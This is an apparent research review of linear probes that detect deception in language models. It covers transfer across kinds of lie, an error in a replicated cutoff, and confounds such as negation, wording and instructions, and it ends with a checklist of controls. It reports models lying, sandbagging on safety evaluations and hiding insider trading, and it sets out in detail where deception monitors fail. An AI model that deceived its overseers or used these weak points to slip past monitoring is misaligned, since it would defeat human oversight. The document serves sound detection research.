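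Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried these methods on more realistic deception in Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using two datasets, one of instruction pairs and one of simple role-plays in which a character has an incentive to lie. They tested the probes on responses Llama wrote itself, including some in which it concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations.

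Although it was trained on simple sentences about facts, the probe separated deceptive from honest responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across the tests. With the cutoff set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. This result is the main early evidence that one direction can detect several kinds of lie.

The other designs performed less consistently. The probe trained on role-play separated deceptive responses from honest ones in the same scenarios, but not from ordinary chat. A probe applied to the activations after a follow-up question about deception separated deceptive responses from ordinary chat nearly perfectly. Probes built on SAE features did somewhat worse throughout, and a probe fitted to a single descriptive question without context worked poorly.

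Apollo Research also found that the main probe scored ordinary chat far lower than the responses in its deception tests, and suggested that the probe might be detecting text *about* deception as well as deception itself. The probe sometimes flagged honest confessions of earlier lies, and averaging its scores across tokens sometimes gave the wrong result even though the individual scores looked reasonable. GPT-4o, given only the transcripts, did about as well as the best probes, although the researchers had spent more effort refining the probes. Much of the deception was evidently visible in the text, so these tests provide little evidence about how well probes detect lies that the text doesn't show.

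Cooney and colleagues later tried to reproduce the work and could match the reported performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe classifies a response by its average score over tokens, so the cutoff should be the value that 1% of the averages for ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the ordinary responses and used the value that 1% of individual token scores exceeded. After the correction, the share of lies caught on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

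Pooling could set the cutoff too low, for example by giving long responses more weight than short ones. Suppose 98 ordinary responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two one-word responses score 5. Those two words are about 0.02% of all the tokens, so the pooled cutoff is 0. The probe counts anything above the cutoff as a lie, so it flags both one-word responses, twice the intended number of false alarms. A cutoff that is too low also catches more real lies, which makes the detector look better than it is.

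The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, and the 73.2% applies only to the role-playing test. But the correction removes much of the support for using the probe as an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the share of lies the probe catches.

Even a correctly calculated cutoff depends on which honest answers are used to set it. If honest answers in a tense scenario score higher than ordinary chat, a cutoff that flags 1% of chat will flag more than 1% of those answers. Al Zami and colleagues also tried cutoffs that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each test set. With these cutoffs, the best result for any of the six detectors on any of the four models was catching 47% of the lies.

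### Training on text the model did not write

Instruction pairs insert a sentence written by a person or another program, but a detector has to catch lies the model generates itself. Al Zami and colleagues cite Kirch and colleagues (2026) for the finding that probes perform worse when trained on text the model did not generate. This is plausible, because a model that is given its reply never selects a false answer itself. Its activations may reflect a mismatch between the prompt and the inserted words, which would be absent when the model generates the lie.

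Training a probe on text the model didn't write doesn't always make it much worse. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on inserted sentences, and it still ranked Llama's own deceptive responses well. Cooney and colleagues trained their follow-up probe on the models' own lies, then tested it and an instruction-pair probe on the prompted trivia lies in Varied Deception. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, was 0.84 for the instruction-pair probe and 0.82 for the follow-up probe. But the two probes also read different tokens and are used to answer different questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who wrote the text.

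A cleaner comparison would keep the prompts, layer and tokens fixed and change only whether the model wrote the replies. If a probe is trained on inserted sentences and tested on a model's own sycophantic lies, both the source of the text and the kind of statement change, so it would be unclear which change caused a poor score.

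## Testing a probe on kinds of lie it was not trained on

Researchers record how well probes transfer in a table. Each row is a probe trained on one kind of lie, each column is a kind of lie used for testing, and each cell gives the AUROC. The cells on the diagonal, where the two kinds match, should come from fresh examples. This table uses made-up numbers:

| Trained on | Tested on role-play | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on denials of knowledge |
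|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Instructed lies | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Denials of knowledge | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.97 |

Every probe in the table works on the kind of lie it was trained on. The role-play probe also ranks instructed lies well, but it ranks denials of knowledge in reverse. Its average over those two cells is 0.52, which is close to chance even though neither score is. Transfer from role-play to instructed lies is also better than transfer the other way.

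### Reading the cells

If two kinds of lie share a direction, a probe trained on one should score high on the other, but a high score can have other causes. In *Rift*, probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) scored 1.000 on each of the other two. *Rift* acknowledges that its lies followed a common template, which the probes may have learned instead.

A high AUROC in any cell also needs to be compared with chance, which isn't always close to 0.5. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions on the same answers as their detectors. On Llama's false denials of hazardous knowledge, one random direction in 40 had an AUROC above 0.926, probably because nearly all of the lies, but few of the honest answers, contain a claim of ignorance. An AUROC of 0.9 on those lies is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found anything related to lying.

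A cell near 0.5 shows that the probe's direction doesn't separate the new lies from honest answers, but another direction might. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each of their ten test sets and got AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of them, including sets on which more general probes did badly. The activations in those sets clearly differed between deceptive and honest answers, but not along the directions the general probes had learned.

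Low transfer scores can also come from the layout of the conversation. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, kept the same prewritten falsehoods and changed the chats around them. Probes trained on plain statements did well on short chats that ended with the falsehood, but poorly when the chat continued afterwards. The probes read only the last token, which in the longer chats was part of small talk. Ending every chat with a request to judge whether it contained lies greatly improved transfer. A request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the problem was that the chats ended in different ways.

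If a cell is well below 0.5, reversing the probe's sign would fix the ranking. But a researcher needs labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know that the sign is wrong, and someone watching for an unfamiliar kind of lie doesn't have them.

### One general probe or several specific ones

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether one well-chosen probe could cover many kinds of deception. Because the wording of the training prompts had mattered far more than the choice of facts, they varied the prompts and kept the facts fixed. They used a language model to write 57 pairs of honest and dishonest prompts. Twenty-three pairs came from a taxonomy of deception, with 16 covering types such as white lies, bluffs and forgery, and seven serving as controls, such as jokes and role-play. The other 34 reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. The researchers trained probes on Gemma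 2 9B and tested them on ten sets of the model's own responses.

The default probe, which uses Apollo Research's original prompts, had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721. Picking the best taxonomy probe separately for each test set gave 0.797. The gains were very uneven:

| Test set | Default probe | Best taxonomy probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (Liars' Bench) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
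| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier lie about a known fact (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about a known fact under pressure (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |

When the model was under pressure to lie, the default probe tended to score truthful answers as more deceptive than lies. The probe that worked best on these lies was built from a prompt telling the model to give the more favourable or convenient answer even if it was inaccurate. In one of these scenarios, the model is a spokesperson for Boeing, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe built from prompts about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may respond to a mismatch between an answer and the model's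 role, which would explain why it flagged an honest answer from a spokesperson who is supposed to protect the company.

The 0.797 is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues ran all the taxonomy probes on each test set and reported the best one. Someone monitoring a model couldn't pick the best probe this way without already knowing which answers are lies. Choosing the best of many results also exaggerates performance. If 16 probes all had a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement had an independent error of about 0.05, the highest measurement would typically be about 0.79. Real probes have correlated errors, which makes this effect smaller.

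Natarajan and colleagues split each test set in two to check how much of the gain was luck. The best probe on one half was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. This is good evidence that different probes suit different test sets, but choosing the best probe for a set still requires labelled lies from that set. The gap between 0.721 and 0.797 also overstates the advantage of specific probes over a general one, because the specific probes were chosen in hindsight and the general one was chosen in advance.

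Natarajan and colleagues argue that knowing in advance what type of deception to expect could let a monitor reach the ceiling. They generated new test data for each of the 16 types, and the matching probe beat the default one on 12 of them. The matching probe ranked among the top three of the 16 probes on eight types, compared with about three types expected by chance. I think these results support only the weaker conclusion that knowing the type often helps. The prompts for the new data also instructed the model which behaviour to engage in, so this still tests transfer between instructions. Many different probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which Natarajan and colleagues take as a sign that the probes partly capture a shared signal of deceptive intent.

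### Transfer across Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues tested probes trained on instruction pairs against the seven settings in Liars' Bench. According to Al Zami and colleagues, these probes were near chance in balanced accuracy on most settings when the cutoff flagged 1% of ordinary answers. A language model that read the transcripts did best overall, but it could not detect false denials of hazardous knowledge because the transcripts don't show what the tested model knows. Among the benchmark's detectors, only a probe trained on the benchmark's own lies could detect these denials. The instruction-pair probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.12 on them.

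When Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at Llama's middle layer, its AUROC on these denials rose to 0.936. Its mean AUROC over five settings was 0.778, compared with 0.682 for the original probe. But the middle-layer probe tended to score the benchmark's insider-trading lies as less deceptive than honest responses.

They also trained probes for Llama on each of six kinds of data, the five settings and the instruction pairs, and tested each probe on all six. Probes averaged 0.983 on the kind they were trained on and 0.732 on the other five, and six of the 30 transfer scores were below 0.5. Training a probe on five kinds together and testing it on the sixth raised the transfer average to 0.850, or 0.915 without the denials of knowledge.

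That last result is better evidence for a shared direction than success by a probe trained on every kind of lie. Such a probe could work by adding unrelated directions together, but that would not help it detect an unrelated kind it was not trained on. Success on a new kind therefore means that the kinds have something in common, though it may be a correlate of lying rather than lying itself.

A direction built without any of the benchmark's lies did equally well in Llama. Al Zami and colleagues took the difference between the model's mean activations in deceptive and honest role-play. When the roles included some about denying knowledge, this persona direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 in the transfer table. The persona direction also beat probes trained on a single setting in Mistral and Gemma. In Qwen it averaged only 0.453, below the 0.559 of the single-setting probes, and getting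 Qwen to stay in role more often barely helped.

### Fabrication, omission and exaggeration

In July 2026, Moustafa and colleagues tested whether the form of the lies in the training data affects transfer. They used DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 examples divided among fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They trained logistic regression probes on each form separately and on a mixture, plus a baseline without DolusChat. They evaluated the probes on four settings from Liars' Bench, at layers 20% and 66% of the way through the network.

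No form of lie was consistently the best to train on. At the earlier layer, training on exaggeration worked best for the convincing game, fabrication for wrong answers to hazardous questions, and omission for denials of hazardous knowledge. At the later layer, fabrication was best for the convincing game and omission for both hazardous settings. The baseline without DolusChat examples was best for the gender secret at both layers, and the mixture was never best.

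This last finding seems to conflict with the benefit Al Zami and colleagues found from combining datasets, but they combined lies from Liars' Bench itself, while DolusChat differs from the benchmark in much more than the form of its lies. Moustafa and colleagues acknowledge that this difference probably contributes to their poor results. They also didn't test whether the differences between training sets were statistically significant, so the exact ordering of the sets may not mean much.

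Their clearest result was another inversion. In Mistral, probes trained on fabrications had AUROCs of only 0.12 to 0.19 on denials of hazardous knowledge, except for a follow-up probe at the earlier layer, which scored 0.42. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents fabrication and these denials in opposite ways. An inverted AUROC doesn't establish this, because a probe that responded to confident and detailed answers, for example, would also give vague denials low scores. The inversion was weaker in Gemma 2 27B, where logistic regression trained on the mixture scored 0.35 and a more flexible classifier scored 0.54.

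### From role-play to sandbagging

Another inversion appears between Apollo Research's role-play and sandbagging datasets. In an independent test on five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on role-play had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so in all five models they usually scored deliberately failed answers as more honest than genuine attempts. Across every pairing of role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, the average AUROC was 0.468 when probes were tested on a different kind of data from their training data, compared with about 0.9 on the same kind.

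Llama-3.3-70B wrote all of these answers and the small models only processed them, so the probes may have picked up how a model processes another model's answers rather than how it represents its own lies. The data also differs in format, since the role-play data is free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data is answers to multiple-choice questions. A probe trained on the sandbagging answers separated them almost perfectly even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests that some superficial feature distinguishes them.

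Sandbagging does not always produce an inversion. Natarajan and colleagues' default probe was close to chance on Gemma's own sandbagging, and a probe built from prompts about concealment did somewhat better. The direction of transfer can also depend on model size. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a probe trained on role-play scored 0.854 on MASK in a 4-billion-parameter model but 0.222 in a 27-billion-parameter one.

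### Lies learned in training

Detectors do much worse on lies that a model has learned to tell through fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues compared the prompted trivia lies in Varied Deception with the lies of their 13 model organisms. Besides the instruction-pair and follow-up probes, they tested a classifier that asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its statement and uses the probabilities of its answers. These are the median results:

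| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues retrained the detectors for each organism, so the drop didn't come from applying one model's probe to another. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the way the researchers built the organisms favoured this method.

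The balanced accuracies understate the transfer because the cutoff was set on ordinary chat and did not suit these conversations. The instruction-pair probe's AUROC of 0.75 is more informative than its balanced accuracy of 0.52 about whether prompted and trained lies have anything in common, and it suggests that they do.

To test whether fine-tuning caused the drop, the researchers also used system prompts to make the original, non-fine-tuned models keep the gender secret. The instruction-pair probe was already near chance in balanced accuracy on these prompted lies, so it seems to have trouble with this kind of secret whether the model is prompted or fine-tuned to keep it. The follow-up probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline. This control covered only the gender secret.

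Al Zami and colleagues got a similar AUROC for trained lies on data from a lie-detection competition. Across eight datasets from models fine-tuned or prompted to lie, an instruction-pair probe averaged 0.784 and their persona direction averaged 0.705. For Llama on Liars' Bench, they found that the persona direction did better than the instruction-pair probe.

### Does the motive for a lie matter?

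The kinds of lie in these tests differ in more than motive, so a probe's poor transfer between them doesn't show that a model represents lies told out of kindness differently from selfish or pressured ones.

In both harm-pressure settings of Liars' Bench, the model's apparent motive for lying is roughly the same, since a truthful answer could help someone do harm. The model gives a wrong answer in one setting and denies knowing the answer in the other. At the earlier layer of Mistral, Moustafa and colleagues' fabrication probe scored 0.64 on the wrong answers and 0.14 on the denials. The form of the statement evidently affects the probe's score a lot, even when the reason for lying is similar.

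Natarajan and colleagues' taxonomy probes use the same factual sentences after every prompt, which keeps the content fixed. The white-lie prompt tells the model to spare people's feelings with a pleasant lie, and the pressure prompt tells it to give the convenient answer. When the researchers grouped the probes by how similarly they scored the test responses, the white-lie probe fell into a group with the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery and tricks. The pressure probe was in another group, with the probes for overt lies, concealment, bluffs, impersonation and partial truths.

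This grouping separates white lies from lies under pressure, but it doesn't follow any obvious division by motive. White lies closely resemble forgery, which would be strange if kindness mattered most. The training data also contains no lies that the model itself tells. The groups may reflect how the model represents different instructions, and may be weak evidence of how it represents lies that it tells for different reasons.

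Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, studied white and malicious lies more directly. They built a direction in Llama-3.1-8B for the contrast between the two and used it to change how the model responded to a user whose cake was slightly burnt and tasted bad. Pushing the model towards white lies made it call the cake divine, while pushing it towards malicious lies produced insults. The content changed from praise to abuse along with the motive, so the direction could represent friendliness. They also assumed that white and malicious lies are at opposite ends of one direction, so their experiment can't show how much the two have in common.

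*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) comes closer to changing the reason for a behaviour without changing the behaviour itself. It compares two equally hostile models, one that hides its hostility and one that sincerely rationalises it. At layers 16 to 21, a probe flagged 96% of the deceptive model's responses, 21% of the sincere model's and 33% of the honest base model's. This suggests that the probe responds to something besides hostility. But the sincere model isn't lying if it believes what it says, so the experiment doesn't compare two motives for lying.

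*AI-LieDar* (2024) sorts scenarios by whether the model might lie for some benefit, to protect a public image, or because of someone's emotions. It studies what models say in these scenarios but does not probe their activations. Ying and colleagues did train probes on sycophantic lies, and found that they transferred poorly to factual truth. But sycophantic lies differ from factual statements in more than motive, so motive may not explain the poor transfer.

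No published study seems to have measured how well probes transfer between lies that have the same content but different motives. Varied Deception contains much of the data needed, but Cooney and colleagues report results for the whole collection and treat a broader range of motives as out of scope.

A direct test could have a model falsely say that Sydney is the capital of Australia for three different reasons: to avoid embarrassing a teacher who has just told her class so, to obey an operator who threatens to replace it, or to win a bet. Each situation would also need honest answers. If probes transferred well between these motives but still failed on denials of knowledge, motive would be unlikely to explain that failure.

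## Ruling out what a probe may be reading instead of deception

Both high and low transfer AUROCs can mislead. Suppose a probe's score rises by 1 when the model lies and by 2 when the prompt asks for role-play. If only the lies in a new test set use role-play, they score 3 and the honest answers score 0. The AUROC is 1, and it would still be 1 if the probe couldn't detect lying at all. If only the honest answers use role-play, they score 2 and the lies score 1. The AUROC is then 0, even though lying affects the activations in the same way in both sets.

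To find out what a probe has learned, researchers need test data that separates lying from whatever accompanied it in training.

### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether probes still work on negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and trained them on affirmative statements. On a new topic, scientific facts, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer. When the researchers negated some of the test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing.

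Next they added the affirmative scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data. The training data now included the original version of every negated fact in the test, but the new probes were still only 53% to 60% accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that accompanies truth in simple sentences. For example, a probe that responded to how well the words go together would fail like this, because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together in both the true sentence and its false negation.

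Bürger and colleagues explained the failure with two directions. They approximated the activation for a statement as

*a* ≈ *μ* + *τt*<sub>G</sub> + *τpt*<sub>P</sub>

where *μ* is the average activation for the topic, *τ* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction *t*<sub>G</sub> always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction *t*<sub>P</sub> is the one described earlier, whose ranking flips for sentences containing "not".

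Going from false to true therefore changes the activation by 2(*t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>) in affirmative statements and by 2(*t*<sub>G</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub>) in negated ones. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements points along *t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>. Its ranking of negated statements depends on the sign of

(*t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>)·(*t*<sub>G</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub>) = |*t*<sub>G</sub>|² − |*t*<sub>P</sub>|²

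If *t*<sub>G</sub> and *t*<sub>P</sub> are equally long, the probe can't rank negated statements, and if *t*<sub>P</sub> is longer, it ranks them in reverse. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels *t*<sub>P</sub> and leaves *t*<sub>G</sub>.

In LLaMA3-8B, the general direction separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on German sentences and on statements joined by "and" or "or". Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA2 models. After they removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Each topic seems to have its own correlates of truth, so the training data should also balance topics.

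Bürger and colleagues then took a classifier trained only on simple statements and tested it on lies that LLaMA3-8B told in role-play. In one scenario, an estate agent who badly needs a sale denies knowing of any pests in a house with termites. The classifier was 93.8% accurate on 49 clear lies and 55 clear honest replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The researchers left out the other half of the responses as ambiguous or unsuitable. The honest version of the scenario describes a house without pests, so the lies and honest replies also follow different prompts.

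Inversions between kinds of lie could arise in the same way, with a common direction masked by another whose sign changes from one set to the next. Researchers know which property to balance for negation, but they still have to identify it for lies about hazardous knowledge or insider trades.

### A shared prompt template

*Rift* found perfect transfer between lies about geography, science and history, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 12 facts per subject. Every lying prompt was an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The probe trained on geography had an AUROC of at least 0.965 on science at every layer, even those near the input. The difference in prompts explains such a strong early signal more easily than a representation of deception does.

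Petr Nyoma, who wrote *Rift*, later added lies from a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false. He also compared three model families. Because their activation spaces differ, he described each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, which gave every model the same 48 coordinates. The mean AUROC was 0.873 when the format changed but the model family stayed the same, and 0.821 when both changed.

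This is better evidence than the perfect scores, because the wording of the fiction game can't explain it. But the prompt asks for a falsehood in both games, so the probe could still be detecting that request. Nyoma also tried steering along a lying direction, but this didn't produce coherent lies.

The lying prompts were also longer, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until the lengths matched. Transfer from English to four other languages stayed at 1.000, and transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2, another small model, stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. But transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The filler had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations, so the padding may have replaced the difference in length with another difference between lies and honest answers.

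### Instructions, style and uncertainty

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar trained probes on Gemma 3 models of four sizes. One set of data contained simple factual lies that a system prompt had ordered, and another contained role-play. The third, which he calls MASK, contains answers that contradict the model's estimated belief. (He credits it to a 2026 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, not to Ren and colleagues.) Probes scored at least 0.98 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but transfer was erratic:

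| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lies → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Simple lies → MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → simple lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| MASK → simple lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| MASK → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

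I don't see a clear trend with model size in Kumar's results, though he concludes that kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. The 27-billion-parameter model has the worst average transfer score, but the 12-billion-parameter model has the best. Kumar also reports that retraining probes at the best layer for the target data did not help, but the starting averages he gives for that check, 0.711 and 0.602 for the two larger models, don't match the 0.575 and 0.418 that follow from his transfer table.

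The simple-lie probe may have been detecting the instruction to lie rather than false statements. In 29% to 41% of the cases where the prompt ordered a lie, the model gave the correct answer anyway. For instance, the 4-billion-parameter model described the beaver when asked which mammal builds a lodge. A probe for false statements should have scored these failed lies like honest answers, but the simple-lie probe separated both successful and failed lies from honest answers with an AUROC of at least 0.998. A classifier that used only the words of the text scored close to chance, so word choice is unlikely to explain the result.

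Kumar acknowledges that the probe might instead be detecting an intention to deceive, which is how Natarajan and colleagues interpret similar probes. This interpretation would make sense if the model had tried to lie and failed. But a model that names the beaver may have ignored the instruction, in which case there was no intention to detect.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) directly tests whether probes detect the instruction to be honest or deceptive. The researchers inserted replies that gave no answer, so none could be a lie, and probes still distinguished honest from deceptive instructions. Such probes did not rank lies consistently when applied to the model's own answers in the researchers' game.

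The reverse test uses falsehoods that don't deceive anyone. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, applies Apollo Research's probes to sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, a medieval peasant's mistaken beliefs, and translations of someone else's lie. The probes often flagged these as deceptive.

Kumar also asked for answers in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a small child's. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the simple-lie probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485. He then added examples in four of the styles to the training data, and the new probe averaged 0.983 on the other four. He attributes the recovery to the more varied training.

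But he had also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34. On those four styles, a probe trained without the extra examples averaged 0.485 at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34, so most of the recovery seems to come from the change of layer. The probe trained with the extra examples could still be detecting the instruction to give a false answer, since every deceptive prompt included one, whatever its style.

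A probe may also be reading the model's uncertainty. Kumar converted the activations at the probe's layer into probabilities for the next token and calculated their entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between entropy and the probe's score was never stronger than 0.454, and its sign varied. Removing the part of the activations related to entropy lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. These results are good evidence that entropy isn't the probe's main signal. They are weaker evidence that the probe isn't reading the model's doubt about the fact itself, since that doubt may not affect the next token. Honest mistakes are a useful control for that kind of doubt.

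### Does one weak component rule out a single direction?

Kumar claims to have "decisively" rejected the idea that deception is represented along a single direction. When he reduced the simple-lie activations to one dimension, the AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.80, but with five dimensions it was above 0.90 in every model.

But the one dimension he kept was the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, which need not be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. In the earlier example with three lies and three honest answers, formality also varied. The first principal component there is about (0.83, 0.55), which mostly tracks formality and gives an AUROC of 0.67. The direction (1, −1) separates the same six answers perfectly.

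The one-component test doesn't rule out a single direction. Kumar's full logistic regression probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on this data. Bürger and colleagues found that their two main truth components made up only about 10% of the variation in raw activations, so we should expect a useful direction to explain little of the total variation. The poor transfer is better evidence against a direction common to all three kinds of lie, although it shows only that these probes didn't find one.

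### Likelihood, persona and obedience

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther. In their original data, every falsehood followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed a neutral one, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. When they put true and false answers after the same persona prompt, many of the probes failed.

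To find out why, they built three test sets in which another property pointed the opposite way from truth:

- **Likelihood:** The prompt contains examples in which wrong answers earn points, so the model comes to expect a false answer.
- **Persona belief:** The model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 = 13. The prompt doesn't tell her to express it.
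- **Obedience:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as (13) and the wrong one as [11], so only the wrong answer follows the instruction.

All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers then trained a new probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three. Its training data covered obedience directly, so passing the obedience test is less informative than passing the other two.

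### The words of the answer

A probe may also respond to the words of a reply. Al Zami and colleagues found this with the persona directions they built from deceptive and honest role-play.

An earlier persona direction had an AUROC of 0.593 at the middle layer for detecting Llama's false denials of hazardous knowledge. The AUROC rose to 0.912 after the addition of four characters who deny knowledge they have, three who sincerely don't know, and three who answer plainly.

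This apparent success may reflect denials of knowledge rather than lying, since 125 of the 139 lies were denials, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that labels every denial a lie has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A direction built from the new characters alone flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials, and essentially none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

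Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies and honest answers with identical wording:

1. They kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials.
2. They averaged the activations over each reply, scored them along the persona direction, and calculated the AUROC.
3. They did the same with 1,000 random directions.
4. They took the middle 95% of the random AUROCs as the range to expect by chance. Its upper edge was 0.733.

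The three main persona directions had AUROCs of 0.712 to 0.721, within the band for random directions. Random directions can score this high because the lies and honest denials answer different questions. The difference in topic shifts the activations, and many random directions pick up part of that shift. An AUROC of 0.72 is therefore not evidence here that a direction detects lying.

They got further evidence by expanding the role-play from 30 questions to 150. On Llama's full set of answers about hazardous knowledge, the persona direction's AUROC fell by 0.134, mostly because of new questions to which honest characters truthfully replied that they didn't know. On the identical denials, its AUROC rose slightly, to just above the edge of the random band. This suggests the wording of denials had contributed to its score on the full set.

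Wording doesn't explain all of the persona direction's success. The direction's mean AUROC across five kinds of lie was 0.899, while 97.5% of directions built from random groups of characters scored below 0.814. Steering Llama along the persona direction in scenarios with an unfavourable secret also cut the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, though the answers took on the deceptive characters' manner of speaking.

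To detect lying when the words are the same, Al Zami and colleagues built a knowledge direction. They used 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After each question they inserted the same denials as the model's reply, then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. The replies were the same in both groups, so their wording couldn't separate them. On identical denials, or the closest equivalent available for Gemma, the results were:

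| Model | Upper edge of random band | Best main persona direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Qwen | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
| Gemma | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

The knowledge direction scored clearly above the random band in Llama and Mistral, and narrowly above it in Qwen. The Gemma comparison had only 34 lies, too few to settle the question. In Mistral, one persona direction also scored above the band, so wording isn't the whole explanation there.

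These results are consistent with a direction that tracks whether the model knows the answer, but they don't establish that it does. A text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the type of question. In Llama, an ordinary instruction-pair probe scored 0.779 on the identical denials, about the same as the knowledge direction. The knowledge direction is also sensitive to wording on more varied text. It scored 0.865 on all of Llama's answers about hazardous knowledge, but removing its wording component reduced the score to 0.349.

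For models fine-tuned to lie, Al Zami and colleagues also run the original model over the fine-tuned model's transcripts as a control. If the original model's activations separate the lies equally well, the text alone may explain the result. On Llama's gender secret, a knowledge direction built in the fine-tuned model scored 0.861, just above a band reaching 0.824, while the original model's activations scored 0.629. In Mistral, the fine-tuned model scored only 0.440.

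### A checklist of controls

| What the probe may be reading | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Negation or another property that changes sign | Balance the property in training and report each half separately | One half ranks well and the other is inverted |
| The prompt template or its length | Change how the prompt elicits lies, and match lengths with natural text | Transfer disappears |
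| The instruction to deceive | Include correct answers given under that instruction, and replies that state nothing | They score as high as lies |
| Role-play or open falsehood | Include honest characters, sarcasm, games and translated lies | The probe flags them |
| Style | Test on styles absent from training, at the same layer | The AUROC falls towards 0.5 |
| Likelihood or obedience | Make the false answer the expected or compliant one | The ranking reverses |
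| Doubt | Include honest mistakes and correct but uncertain answers | They score like lies |
| The words of the reply | Compare identical replies, and try a simple text rule | The rule does as well as the probe |
| A chance alignment with the test data | Score random directions on the same answers | The probe falls inside the random band |
| The text of a fine-tuned model's lies | Run the original model over the same transcripts | It separates the lies equally well |

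Researchers should choose the probe's layer, token position and sign before running these tests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also recommends evaluating the same probe direction in every condition and reporting results from retrained probes alongside.

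## Separating the shared part of a lie's representation from the part specific to its kind

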